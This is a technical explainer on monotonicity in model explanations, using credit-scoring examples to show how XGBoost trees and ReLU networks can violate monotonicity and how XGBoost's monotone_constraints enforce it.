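# Monotonicity assumptions in explanations of machine-learning models

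## What monotonicity means for a model and for its explanation

A machine-learning model is monotone in an input feature if raising that feature, with all others fixed, either never lowers the output or never raises it. For example, a model that estimates the chance that a borrower will repay is monotone in income if a higher income never lowers the estimate. Many readers of model explanations assume this property, and some explanation methods can give wrong results without it. Two common kinds of model, gradient-boosted decision trees and feed-forward neural networks, lack it unless their builders impose it.

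US credit rules require lenders to tell rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes sample reasons from the regulation, including "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An applicant who reads this will conclude that a higher income would help.

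Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 0.50. For this applicant, the model returns 0.46 at her present income of $30,000, 0.52 at $35,000, 0.49 at $40,000 and 0.58 at $45,000 (the figures are invented). The notice is correct that a raise to $35,000 would get her the loan, but a raise to $40,000 would not. Her conclusion depends on the estimate never falling as income rises, and she cannot tell from the notice whether the model behaves that way.

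Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call her expectation a monotonicity rule. Under this rule, a person with a higher income should, all else equal, be at least as likely to repay. They state the rule for the true probability of repayment given the features, not for the model's estimate of it, and note that even the true probability can break the rule, because exceptionally high incomes can go with volatile self-employment or irregular cash flow. If a model's estimate dips as income rises, the dip may therefore reflect a flaw in the model or a real pattern among borrowers. The definitions that follow apply to any function and do not determine which of these is the case.

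### One feature, some features, all features

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features and $f(x)$ for the model's output. The model is monotone (nondecreasing) in feature $i$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \ne i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

*Talking Trees* (2025), a paper on building decision trees with a language model, uses this form. For a feature that should lower the estimate, such as missed payments, the last inequality is reversed. The property is refuted by a single violation, which is a pair of inputs that differ only in the feature concerned and whose outputs are in the wrong order, like the applicant at $35,000 and at $40,000.

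Monotonicity must hold for every pair of inputs that differ only in the feature in question, whatever values the other features share. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which more debt makes applicants less attractive at low incomes and more attractive at higher ones. As debt rises, the score for any single applicant may only rise or only fall, but the model is still not monotone in debt because the direction depends on the applicant's income.

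A stronger property concerns all the features together. Let a classifier $\kappa$ assign each input to one of several ordered classes, say from rejection to approval, and write $a \le b$ when $a_i \le b_i$ for every feature. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, call the classifier fully monotone if

$$a \le b \quad \Rightarrow \quad \kappa(a) \preceq \kappa(b),$$

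where $\preceq$ is the order of the classes. This is the same as being monotone in every feature, since one can walk from $a$ to $b$ by raising one feature at a time and no step can lower the class. Two applicants of whom one has the higher income and the other the longer job history are not comparable in this sense, and the definition leaves the model free to rank them either way.

Other papers express the same idea differently. For yes/no features, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes a monotone classifier as one whose positive decisions stay positive when some features flip from 0 to 1. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) defines monotonicity for a single class, which is monotone if every input below a member of the class is also in the class. With two outcomes and inputs ordered feature by feature, a classifier is fully monotone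 exactly when the rejected class meets that condition. A lender who rejects one applicant then also rejects anyone whose values are no higher in any feature.

A monotonicity constraint restricts a model's training or architecture to make it monotone in chosen features, which may not be all of its features. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) benchmarks boosted trees in credit risk using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. In each library, the modeller can require an increasing relation, a decreasing one or neither for each numeric feature, but cannot constrain categorical features such as the purpose of a loan, which have no natural order. Marques-Silva and colleagues, by contrast, assume that every feature has an ordered and bounded range. A lender can therefore constrain income and debt correctly and reasonably call the model monotone, but still not have the fully monotone classifier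 that a proof about explanations requires.

### Scores, labels and slopes

Most classifiers compute a score first and derive the class from it. With two classes and a fixed cut-off, a monotone score guarantees a monotone class label, because a rising score cannot drop back below the cut-off. But a monotone label does not guarantee a monotone score. If the applicant's estimates at $35,000 and $40,000 were 0.57 and 0.53, the decision would change from rejection to approval and stay there, so the label would be monotone over these incomes even though the score dips. The dip doesn't matter to an applicant who cares only about approval, but lenders also set interest rates, and if the rate depends on the score, the dip costs her money.

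With three or more classes, even the first guarantee can fail. *A Novel Machine Learning Approach to Data Inconsistency* (2021) distinguishes monotone class probabilities from a monotone prediction. The probabilities are monotone if, for each class $k$, the chance of class $k$ or lower never increases as the features increase. Whether the prediction is also monotone depends on how the model picks a class from these probabilities. Suppose a model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for a low, middle and high credit grade, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 at a higher income. The chance of a low grade has fallen and the chance of a low or middle grade is still 0.6, so the probabilities are monotone. But a rule that picks the most probable grade moves the applicant from high to middle, while a rule that picks the median grade gives middle both times. The paper credits Kotłowski and Słowiński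 with the general result that the median and the mean, which are the best predictions under absolute and squared error, are monotone whenever the probabilities are.

A positive slope at a single input is a weaker condition than either of these. For a smooth model, being monotone in feature $i$ means that $\partial f / \partial x_i \ge 0$ at every input. *ParamBoost* (2026), which builds models from pieces of cubic curves, imposes a condition of this kind on each constrained feature's curve at every point. A positive slope at the applicant's own income describes the curve only at that point, and the curve could still fall at an income a few thousand dollars higher.

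The slope of a tree model is hardly informative about monotonicity, because the output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at certain values. The derivative is therefore zero at nearly every input, whether the jumps go up or down. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which predicts how well substances dissolve, writes its constraints as derivatives but defines them for boosted trees by comparing points. If one feature increases and the others stay fixed, the prediction must not move in the wrong direction.

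### The models and the explanations

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features ("is income above $32,000?") and returns a fixed number at the end of the branch. A gradient-boosted tree model adds up many small trees, $F = F_0 + \sum_t \eta_t f_t$. Training fits each new tree $f_t$ to the errors left by the sum so far, and the step size $\eta_t$ scales the tree's contribution. XGBoost is a widely used library for such models. A feed-forward neural network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with weights that can be positive or negative, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

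Many explanation methods treat the model as a black box, querying it with inputs without access to its internals. These methods differ in the kind of explanation they return.

An attribution gives each feature a share of one prediction score, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Several methods compute these shares relative to a baseline, a set of reference values that stand in for absent features. Their attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Baseline Shapley, which belongs to the same family as SHAP, switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all orders. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. LIME instead samples points around the input, fits a linear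 model to the outputs there, and reports the linear model's weights.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually as close to the original input as the method can find, that would have received a different decision. A standard example is "Had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved the loan."

A sufficient set is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If income and debt form a sufficient set for a rejection, no change to job history, savings or any other feature can reverse it. Formally, a set $S$ is sufficient for the class $c$ of input $v$ if every input $x$ with $x_i = v_i$ for all $i \in S$ also has $\kappa(x) = c$. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature makes it insufficient.

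### Other properties under the same name

Papers on explanation also use the word "monotonicity" for properties that have little to do with the direction of a feature.

Set monotonicity holds if, whenever some revealed features are enough for the original prediction with the rest masked, revealing more features never changes that prediction. The order is over sets of features, and the features' values stay fixed. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use "monotonic" both in this sense and for the fully monotone classifier.

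A ranking has nested best subsets if the best $n$ features for reproducing a prediction are always among the best $n+1$. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, call this property monotonicity in the set of important features. It relates the best sets of successive sizes and allows a larger set to reproduce the prediction less well than a smaller one.

A small points system shows that these properties are distinct. An applicant gets 3 points for income, loses 2 for savings and gets 2 for time in her job. A masked feature counts as 0, and the lender approves at 3 points or more. Her total is 3, so she gets the loan. Income alone also gives 3 points and an approval, but revealing savings as well lowers the total to 1, a rejection, so set monotonicity fails. The classifier is still fully monotone if raising a feature's value never lowers the score. Its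 best subsets of each size, ranked by points, are also nested: income, then income and time in the job, then all three.

When some features are fixed at an input's values and the others are redrawn from the data distribution, the prediction has some probability of staying the same. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, for any classifier on discrete features, the average of this probability over all inputs never falls as features are added to the fixed set. This guarantee does not extend to the explanation of a single prediction, such as one applicant's rejection.

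The attribution axiom, which Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity, constrains the explanation method. If the model is nondecreasing in feature $i$ and that feature's value rises while the other features and the baseline stay fixed, the attribution of feature $i$ should not fall. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) explains that baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom and integrated gradients does not.

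Chen also studies pairwise monotonicity, which compares two features of one model. For example, a payment overdue by more than two months should raise the estimated risk of default at least as much as one overdue by between one and two months. Strong monotonicity, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines for SHAP, compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much to the output in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the second must be at least as large.

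"Monotonicity" is also the name of at least two scores for attributions. The score in the AIX360 toolkit, from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), checks whether the class probability rises as each feature with a positive attribution is changed from its base value to its actual value, starting with the least important. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) defines its score as a rank correlation between the attributions and how imprecise the prediction becomes without each feature. A good score on either is not evidence that the model is monotone in a feature such as income.

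### What each explanation method assumes

A missing assumption can cause two kinds of error. Sometimes the method's output is false because it presents a set as sufficient when the set is not. In other cases the output is true, but the reader draws a false conclusion from it, as the loan applicant did.

Two methods are examples of the first kind. The findAXp algorithm of Marques-Silva and colleagues looks for a sufficient set of features by testing only the extreme values of the features it sets free. They prove that the result is sufficient when the classifier is fully monotone. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image models, using concepts instead of features. Its simplified check relies on set monotonicity in the model's head, the part that turns an internal representation into a class. The paper tests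 this assumption empirically by adding random concepts to sets that have already passed the check.

Attributions are of the second kind, and for them monotonicity would determine only the direction of a feature's effect. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an output that is zero unless all $d$ features are present. Each feature then receives $f(x)/d$ regardless of its value, so the attributions don't show which change would move the prediction most.

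| Explanation method | Monotonicity assumption | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient set from findAXp (Marques-Silva and colleagues) | Fully monotone classifier | Correctness: without it the set may not guarantee the prediction |
| Sufficient set of concepts (*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*) | Set monotonicity of the model's head | Correctness: without it a further concept may undo the prediction |
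| One importance ranking for all subset sizes (Møller and colleagues) | Nested best subsets | Correctness of the claim that the top $n$ features are the best $n$, for every $n$ |
| Counterfactual explanation | None for the changed input itself | Reader's inference that going further in the same direction is also safe |
| Main reasons in a credit notice | None for naming the feature | Reader's inference that more (or less) of the feature helps |
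| LIME weight | None for the local fit | Reader's inference that the direction holds beyond the neighbourhood |
| Baseline Shapley, integrated gradients | None for the calculation | Reader's inference from the sign of a number to the effect of a change |

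## How a boosted-tree model breaks monotonicity

XGBoost can produce a model that violates monotonicity even when its training labels do not. The algorithm builds trees to lower the error on the training data, and it does not check whether the output rises or falls with a feature unless the modeller adds a constraint.

### How XGBoost grows its trees

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, define the quantity that training tries to minimise as

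$$\sum_i l(y_i, \hat{y}_i) + \sum_t \Big( \gamma T_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \sum_j w_{tj}^2 \Big).$$

The loss $l$ measures how far the prediction $\hat{y}_i$ for training example $i$ is from its label $y_i$. Tree $t$ has $T_t$ leaves, and $w_{tj}$ is the weight of leaf $j$, the number the tree adds to the score of every input that reaches the leaf. $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty per leaf, and $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large weights.

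XGBoost adds the trees in turn and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Before each new tree, it computes two numbers for every training example: the gradient $g_i$, which is the first derivative of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and the Hessian $h_i$, which is the second derivative. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of these numbers over the examples in one leaf. Apart from the leaf charge, giving that leaf the weight $w$ changes the objective by approximately

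$$G w + \tfrac{1}{2}(H + \lambda) w^2.$$

This is lowest at

$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda},$$

where it equals $-\tfrac{1}{2} G^2/(H+\lambda)$. For squared error, $l = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - \hat{y})^2$, the gradient is $\hat{y} - y$ and the Hessian is 1. With $\lambda = 0$, the weight of a leaf is then the average residual of its examples, meaning the average amount by which their labels exceed the current predictions.

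The leaves come from splits. A split on a feature sends examples below some threshold to the left and the rest to the right, and its gain is the resulting drop in the objective. Write $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$ for all the examples before the split, and $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ for the same quantity computed from the sums on each side ($G_L$ and $H_L$ on the left, $G_R$ and $H_R$ on the right). The gain is then

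$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q_L + Q_R - Q) - \gamma.$$

There are too many possible trees to compare them all, so Chen and Guestrin use a greedy search. It computes the gain of every candidate split at the root, makes the one with the highest gain, and repeats the search in each of the two resulting groups. The algorithm never revisits a split based on later splits further down the tree. The step size $\eta$, also called the learning rate, is usually below 1 so that each tree leaves some of the error for later trees to correct.

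The gain formula uses $G_L$ and $G_R$ only in squared terms, so a split that gives richer applicants a lower weight can have just as high a gain as one that gives them a higher weight.

### From one tree to the whole model

If every tree in the sum is monotone in income, so is the whole model, because no tree's output falls when income rises. A violation therefore requires at least one non-monotone tree. One isn't always enough, since a drop of 1 point at $40,000 in one tree is outweighed if another tree rises by 2 points at the same income. For yes/no outcomes, the sum is usually the log-odds of a yes. Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves their order, so the same reasoning applies to the probabilities.

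A single tree can fail to be monotone in two ways. First, a split can be in the wrong order, so that the side with the higher income gets the lower weight. Second, two leaves in different branches can violate monotonicity even though every split is in the right order, which makes the violation harder to spot. A comment in *test monotonic contraints*, a file of test code for tree models, describes how a descendant of the left child may still exceed the right child even if the two children of every split are in order.

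### Thirteen applicants

Even a small invented dataset can produce the second kind of failure. It has thirteen loan applicants, each with two yes/no features (high income and savings) and a known repayment score that the model should learn to predict.

| Applicants | High income | Savings | Repayment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 8 |
| 6 | yes | no | 5 |
| 0 | yes | yes | unknown |

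These labels are monotone. Applicants with one of the two advantages score higher than those with neither, and monotonicity does not require any particular order between applicants with only savings and those with only income.

Let XGBoost minimise squared error from a starting score of 0, with $\lambda = \gamma = 0$, a learning rate of 1 and trees of depth 2, which means at most two splits on the way to any leaf. At the root there are two candidate splits:

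- Splitting on income puts seven applicants on the left, with an average score of 8/7, or 1.14, and six on the right with an average of 5. The right side has no error left. On the left, the squared errors add up to 54.9.
- Splitting on savings puts twelve applicants on the left, half of them with score 0 and half with 5. Their average is 2.5 and their squared errors add up to 75. The one applicant on the right has no error.

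XGBoost splits on income first because that leaves a smaller error than splitting on savings. The formula gives a gain of 24.0 for income and 14.0 for savings. A second split then separates the left side into the applicant with savings, who gets 8, and the six without, who get 0. Nobody on the right side has savings, so there is nothing to split and the leaf keeps its weight of 5.

The tree now predicts all thirteen scores exactly. But a new applicant with both high income and savings goes right at the first split and gets 5, while an applicant with only savings gets 8. If the second applicant's income becomes high and her savings stay the same, her score falls by 3 points. Adding more trees does not help, because all the residuals are already zero.

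Both splits in this tree are in the expected order. The average is higher with high income than without it (5 against 1.14), and within the left branch, which holds the cases without high income, it is higher with savings than without (8 against 0). The tree still violates monotonicity because, for someone with savings, gaining high income lowers the prediction from 8 to 5.

The size of the violation depends on the settings. Lowering the learning rate alone doesn't change it in the end, because each tree repeats the same splits on smaller residuals and the predictions still approach 8 and 5. Raising $\lambda$ does change it, because this shrinks the value of a leaf with one applicant much more than that of a leaf with six. The savings-only applicant then keeps a large residual, so XGBoost soon starts splitting on savings first. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.3, this happens from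 the fifth tree on, and the drop shrinks from 3 points to about 0.35. With the same $\lambda$ and a learning rate of 1, it happens from the second tree on, and the violation disappears. A modeller who changed these settings to improve accuracy could create or remove a violation without noticing.

### What causes the violation

The greedy search is one cause. If the first split had been on savings, the tree would have given 8 to everyone with savings and then separated the others into 0 and 5 by income. This tree also fits all thirteen applicants exactly, and it is fully monotone, since an applicant with both advantages gets 8. XGBoost doesn't choose it because the search compares errors after one split, when splitting on income gives the lower error, rather than after two, when both trees have the same error.

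The tree also contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Savings add 8 points without high income and nothing with it. Trees of depth 1 cannot represent this, because each makes a single split, so in their sum each feature has the same effect for every applicant. If XGBoost grew such trees on the same data, it would approach a model that adds 5 points for high income and 8 for savings, and an applicant with both would get 13. That model is monotone, but limiting the depth to 1 does not guarantee monotonicity in general. It prevents the direction of a feature's effect from depending on another feature, but the score can still rise and fall as a single feature increases.

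Some interactions are real. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model in which extra debt is a bad sign at low incomes and a good one at high incomes. If that pattern were real, an accurate tree would have to reverse the effect of debt between its low-income and high-income branches. The 13-applicant data contain no evidence of an interaction, because observing one would require an applicant with both high income and savings.

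This absence of data is the most important cause in the example. A tree returns the weight of whichever leaf an input falls into, even for combinations of features that never occur in training. The prediction of 5 for an applicant with both features is an average over six people without savings. Training never penalises this prediction because the training data include no applicant with both features.

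Correlated features produce many such gaps. In the example, high income and high savings never occur together. In real loan data, this year's salary and last year's are usually close, so few applicants have a high value for one and a low value for the other. Raising one while holding the other fixed therefore soon produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Correlation can also make a feature nearly redundant. Once a tree has split on this year's salary, last year's may add little except chance differences, so a later split on it can raise or lower the prediction.

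Label noise can cause a violation even where the feature varies widely. Suppose that 80% of borrowers in one income band repay and 84% in the next band up, and that the training data contain 25 borrowers from each. By chance alone, the higher band will show the lower repayment rate nearly three times in ten. A tree that splits between the two bands then learns the wrong order. With 2,500 borrowers in each band, this would happen about once in ten thousand samples. Deep trees split the data into small groups, so this error is more likely than the size of the whole dataset suggests.

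A notebook by Ethen (2020) shows a monotonicity violation in a model trained on real data. Ethen trained XGBoost, with trees of depth 5, to predict the median house value in each of 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods from the 1990 census. Ethen then varied one neighbourhood's median income from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, in the dataset's units, and held the other seven features fixed. The predicted house value rose from 1.09 to 3.19 as income went from 1 to 8, then fell to 2.99 at 9 and 2.90 at 10. Because only income changed, this fall violates monotonicity. Ethen attributes results of this kind to sparse or noisy data, but the experiment cannot show which of the two was responsible.

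### How the constraint works

XGBoost has a parameter, `monotone_constraints`, that rules out such violations. According to the official documentation, *Monotonic Constraints*, it takes one number per feature: 1 for an increasing constraint, −1 for a decreasing one and 0 for none.

The mechanism is visible in the source code. Debian's *split_evaluator.h* is a file from version 3.0.4 that contains a copy of the relevant routines for one type of hardware. For an increasing constraint, the routines do three things:

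1. They compute the weights of the two children of a candidate split. If the left weight is higher than the right, they set the gain to minus infinity, so XGBoost never chooses the split.
2. After an accepted split on a constrained feature, they compute the midpoint of the two weights, $m = (w_L + w_R)/2$. This becomes an upper bound for the left child and a lower bound for the right child.
3. They pass all bounds on to later descendants. If the best weight for a node lies outside its bounds, the node gets the nearest bound instead, and the gain of any further split uses these adjusted weights.

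Splits on unconstrained features pass the bounds on unchanged. For a decreasing constraint, the order check and the bounds are reversed.

These rules are enough to make a tree monotone. Take two inputs that differ only in income. They follow the same path through the tree until a split on income separates them, because every other test has the same result for both. The input with the lower income then goes left, where every leaf is at most $m$, and the other goes right, where every leaf is at least $m$, so the input with the higher income cannot get the lower weight. If no split separates them, they reach the same leaf and get the same weight. Since every tree is monotone, so is their sum.

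The argument does not depend on the training data, so the guarantee also covers combinations of features that no training example has. This is an advantage over testing a finished model on a sample of inputs, which may miss violations between the points tested.

In Ethen's notebook, adding the constraint on median income removed the dip. The prediction for the same neighbourhood rose to 4.18 at an income of 9 and stayed there at 10, where the unconstrained model had predicted 2.90. The average error on test data rose slightly. On the credit datasets in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, the loss of accuracy from monotonicity constraints ranged from almost nothing to about 2.9%.

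### The thirteen applicants again

With an increasing constraint on both features, the first tree begins as before, with a split on income. The weights, 1.14 and 5, increase from left to right, so XGBoost accepts the split. No leaf on the left may now exceed the midpoint, $(1.14 + 5)/2 = 3.07$, and no leaf on the right may fall below it.

On the left side, XGBoost again splits on savings. The six applicants without savings get 0. The applicant with savings would get 8, but the bound limits her score to 3.07. The right side keeps its weight of 5. After one tree, twelve applicants have the correct score and the savings-only applicant's score is 4.93 points too low.

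Only this one error remains for the second tree to correct. A split on income would give an average residual of 0.70 to applicants without high income and 0 to those with it. XGBoost rejects this split because the order is wrong, though the split on savings has a higher gain and would have been chosen anyway. That split gives 0 to applicants without savings and 4.93 to the one applicant with savings.

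The sum of the two trees fits all thirteen applicants. A new applicant with both features gets 5 from the first tree and 4.93 from the second, or 9.93 in total. For an applicant with savings, gaining a high income now raises the score from 8 to 9.93.

Monotonicity only requires a score of 8 or more for such a person, and the data don't favour any particular value in that range. The constrained model's exact score of 9.93 is a by-product of the midpoint rule, as a comparison with a different rule shows.

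Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, argue that the midpoint rule, as it worked in LightGBM, another boosting library, restricts trees more than monotonicity requires. Their alternative uses the right child's actual weight as the bound for the left child, and updates the bounds as that side of the tree changes. In the 13-applicant example, this raises the cap for the savings-only applicant from 3.07 to 5. The second tree then has to add only 3 points, and an applicant with both features gets 8.

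All the models below predict the thirteen training labels exactly, or come as close as one likes with more trees.

| Model | Score with both features | Effect of high income on an applicant with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, first split on income | 5 | −3 |
| Unconstrained, first split on savings | 8 | 0 |
| Unconstrained, trees of depth 1 | 13 | +5 |
| Constrained, midpoint bounds | 9.93 | +1.93 |
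| Constrained, bounds of Auguste and colleagues | 8 | 0 |

No accuracy test on applicants like these thirteen could distinguish between the models, but the explanation of the income effect would differ for each model. In the first, the effect would have the opposite sign for anyone with savings.

### Limits of the constraint

Auguste and colleagues give an example in which the midpoint rule reduces accuracy within a tree. The output has to increase from left to right, and the first split gives 0.3 to the left and 0.6 to the right. A second split divides the right side into an upper part with 0.5 and a lower part with 0.8. Some points at the lower left have a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 for them would be compatible with the 0.8 to their right, but the midpoint rule caps their prediction at 0.45. Their faster method, which keeps one pair of bounds per leaf, allows 0.5. Their slower method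 keeps separate bounds for different parts of a leaf and reaches 0.7. Later trees can often make up such a shortfall, as the second tree did for the savings-only applicant, so the practical effect is smaller than the example suggests. On a census dataset of about 49,000 people, Auguste and colleagues' best method reduced the loss by up to 1% early in training and by around 0.1% later.

The search is also still greedy, since it chooses a split on a constrained feature for its immediate gain and ignores the bounds that the split will impose on the nodes below. Auguste and colleagues therefore propose multiplying the gain of such splits by a factor below 1 near the top of the tree. If only income were constrained in the 13-applicant example, any factor below 0.58 would make the tree split on savings first, and a single tree would then fit every applicant without a violation.

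Many XGBoost models group each feature's values into bins and consider splits only at the borders between bins. This leaves fewer candidate splits, and a monotonicity constraint may rule out all of them, in which case the tree stops growing at that point. The XGBoost documentation warns that this may make trees unnecessarily shallow and suggests raising `max_bin`, the maximum number of bins.

The monotonicity guarantee does not cover missing values, because it compares higher incomes with lower ones and a missing income is neither. Chen and Guestrin's algorithm learns from the data which side of a split to use for examples with missing values. An applicant who leaves the income field blank may go to the high-income side, and would then lose points by reporting a low income.

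The guarantee also covers only changes to one feature with the others fixed, while a pay rise may change several at once. If a lender's model uses both income and the ratio of the loan to income, a pay rise increases income and lowers the ratio. If only income is constrained, the lower ratio can still reduce the score. To prevent this, the lender also has to constrain the model so that the score never rises as the ratio rises.

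XGBoost will also enforce a monotonicity constraint when the true relationship is not monotone. The example in its documentation uses simulated data in which the response to the first feature is $5x_1 + \sin(10\pi x_1)$. This function rises overall but oscillates, falling for instance from 1.25 at $x_1 = 0.05$ to −0.25 at $x_1 = 0.15$. The unconstrained model reproduces the oscillations, while the constrained model flattens them. An explanation of the constrained model would therefore show a monotone response, which is true of the model but not of the process that generated the data.

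### Several outputs and the changes of 2026

In 2026 XGBoost extended the constraint to vector-leaf trees, a newer type of tree. When a model has several outputs, such as one score for each credit grade, XGBoost by default builds a separate tree for each one. A vector-leaf tree serves all outputs at once and stores a list of weights in each leaf. According to XGBoost (2026), vector-leaf trees achieved a lower loss on held-out data for nine of ten multiclass datasets, and the developers recommend trying them first for such problems.

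Until recently, following this advice meant giving up monotonicity constraints. XGBoost's *3.2.0 (2026 Feb 09)* (2026) listed them among the features missing from vector-leaf trees, noting that they "are not defined when the output is a vector". Version 3.4.0 followed on August 4, and XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026) describes vector leaves as complete for the histogram tree method, though still experimental. The documentation now defines the constraint for vector-leaf trees as applying in the same direction to each output separately.

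The treatment of wrongly ordered splits is different here. A vector-leaf split may be in the right order for one output and in the wrong order for another, and rejecting it would sacrifice the first for the second. XGBoost therefore keeps the split and gives both children the same weight for each output that is in the wrong order. Without bounds or the optional L1 penalty, which also shrinks weights, this common weight is

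$$w_L = w_R = -\frac{G_L + G_R}{H_L + H_R + 2\lambda}.$$

In the second tree of the 13-applicant example, a wrongly ordered split on income would get a weight of 4.93/13, or 0.38, on both sides, so the output would be flat in income at that split. XGBoost's reduced gradient, a training shortcut for models with many outputs, still does not support the monotonicity constraint.

Applying one direction to every output makes sense when the outputs are, say, a low, a middle and a high estimate of the same quantity. It is less useful for classes. A classifier usually turns its scores $F_k$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

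$$p_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}},$$

so each probability depends on the other scores too. Suppose that an applicant's scores for a low, middle and high credit grade are all 0, and that a higher income raises them to 2, 1 and 1. Every score has risen, as an increasing constraint requires. But the probability of the low grade has gone up from 33% to 58%, and those of the middle and high grades have fallen to 21% each. A lender who constrained income upward in this model would have no guarantee that a higher income improves anyone's grade.

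## How a feed-forward network breaks monotonicity

Whether a feed-forward network's output rises or falls with a feature depends on the signs of the network's weights and on which units are active at a given input. Ordinary training does not restrict those signs, so the output can rise with a feature at some inputs and fall with it at others.

### The slope of a small network

Take a network with one hidden layer and the activation function $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$, the rectified linear unit or ReLU. Its output is

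$$f(x) = c + \sum_k v_k \,\mathrm{relu}(w_k \cdot x + b_k).$$

Here $w_k$ holds the input weights of unit $k$, $v_k$ is its output weight, and the bias $b_k$ shifts the point at which the unit switches on. A unit is active when $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ is positive. It then passes this sum on unchanged, while an inactive unit returns 0. Only active units therefore contribute to the slope in feature $i$:

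$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k \text{ active}} v_k w_{ki}.$$

The slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit that is on. Each term is a fixed number, positive if the unit's input weight and output weight have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. The slope stays constant until a change in the input switches a unit on or off, which adds a term to the sum or removes one. If a unit with a large enough negative term switches on, a rising output starts to fall.

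Two units are enough to show this. Consider the hump function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1).$$

When $x$ is below 0, neither unit is active and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and the slope is +1. Above 1, both are active, and the slope is $1 - 2 = -1$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then falls to 0 at $x = 2$ and −1 at $x = 3$. The inputs 1 and 2 violate increasing monotonicity because the larger input gives the smaller output.

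In a network with several features, the value of one feature at which a unit switches on can depend on the others. Let $x$ be income and $z$ be debt in $\mathrm{relu}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x + z - 1)$. At $z = 0$ this is the hump function, so the output rises until $x = 1$. At $z = 1$ the second unit is active for every positive income, so the output falls as income rises from zero. Whether more income raises or lowers the output therefore depends on debt, as it can in a tree with an interaction.

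### Why monotone labels don't prevent it

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs at the training inputs. Suppose there are three training examples, with inputs 0, 0.5 and 1.5 and labels 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The labels never fall as the input rises. The hump function fits all three exactly, so its loss is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it. But its output falls from 1 at $x = 1$ to 0.5 at $x = 1.5$.

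A violation can also lie beyond the data. Suppose that every training input is below 1. For squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the second unit's output weight is

$$\sum_n \big(f(x_n) - y_n\big)\,\mathrm{relu}(x_n - 1),$$

up to a constant factor. Every term is zero because the unit is inactive on all the data. The same is true for its input weight and bias, so the unit keeps the values that it had before training. Those values are usually random and as likely to be negative as positive, so a unit that switches on just past the highest training income is about as likely to push the score down as up. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would shrink its effect without changing the direction.

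Mikulincer and Reichman (2022) note in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that standard training methods do not guarantee a monotone network, even when the training data are monotone.

Networks and trees also differ outside the range of the data. A tree's output is constant beyond its last threshold, while a ReLU network's output continues in a straight line after the last unit has switched, with a slope equal to the sum of the active units' slopes. The hump function, for example, has fallen to −8 at $x = 10$.

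### Non-negative weights

A feed-forward network cannot violate monotonicity if all its weights except the biases are zero or positive and its activation function never decreases. If one input rises, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, so no unit's output in that layer can fall either. The same argument then applies to each later layer, since none of its inputs has fallen. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this as a proof by induction. El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022), in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*, use the same condition to guarantee that the networks they explain are fully monotone.

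The derivative gives the same result. In a network of any depth, $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is a sum over all paths from input $i$ to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes of the activation functions it passes through. If none of these factors is negative, the derivative cannot be negative.

The condition that the activation function never decreases is easy to overlook. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent meet it, but SiLU, a popular smooth relative of ReLU, falls slightly as its input rises towards about −1.28. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) start from an architecture that uses SiLU and replace it with ReLU in their monotone version.

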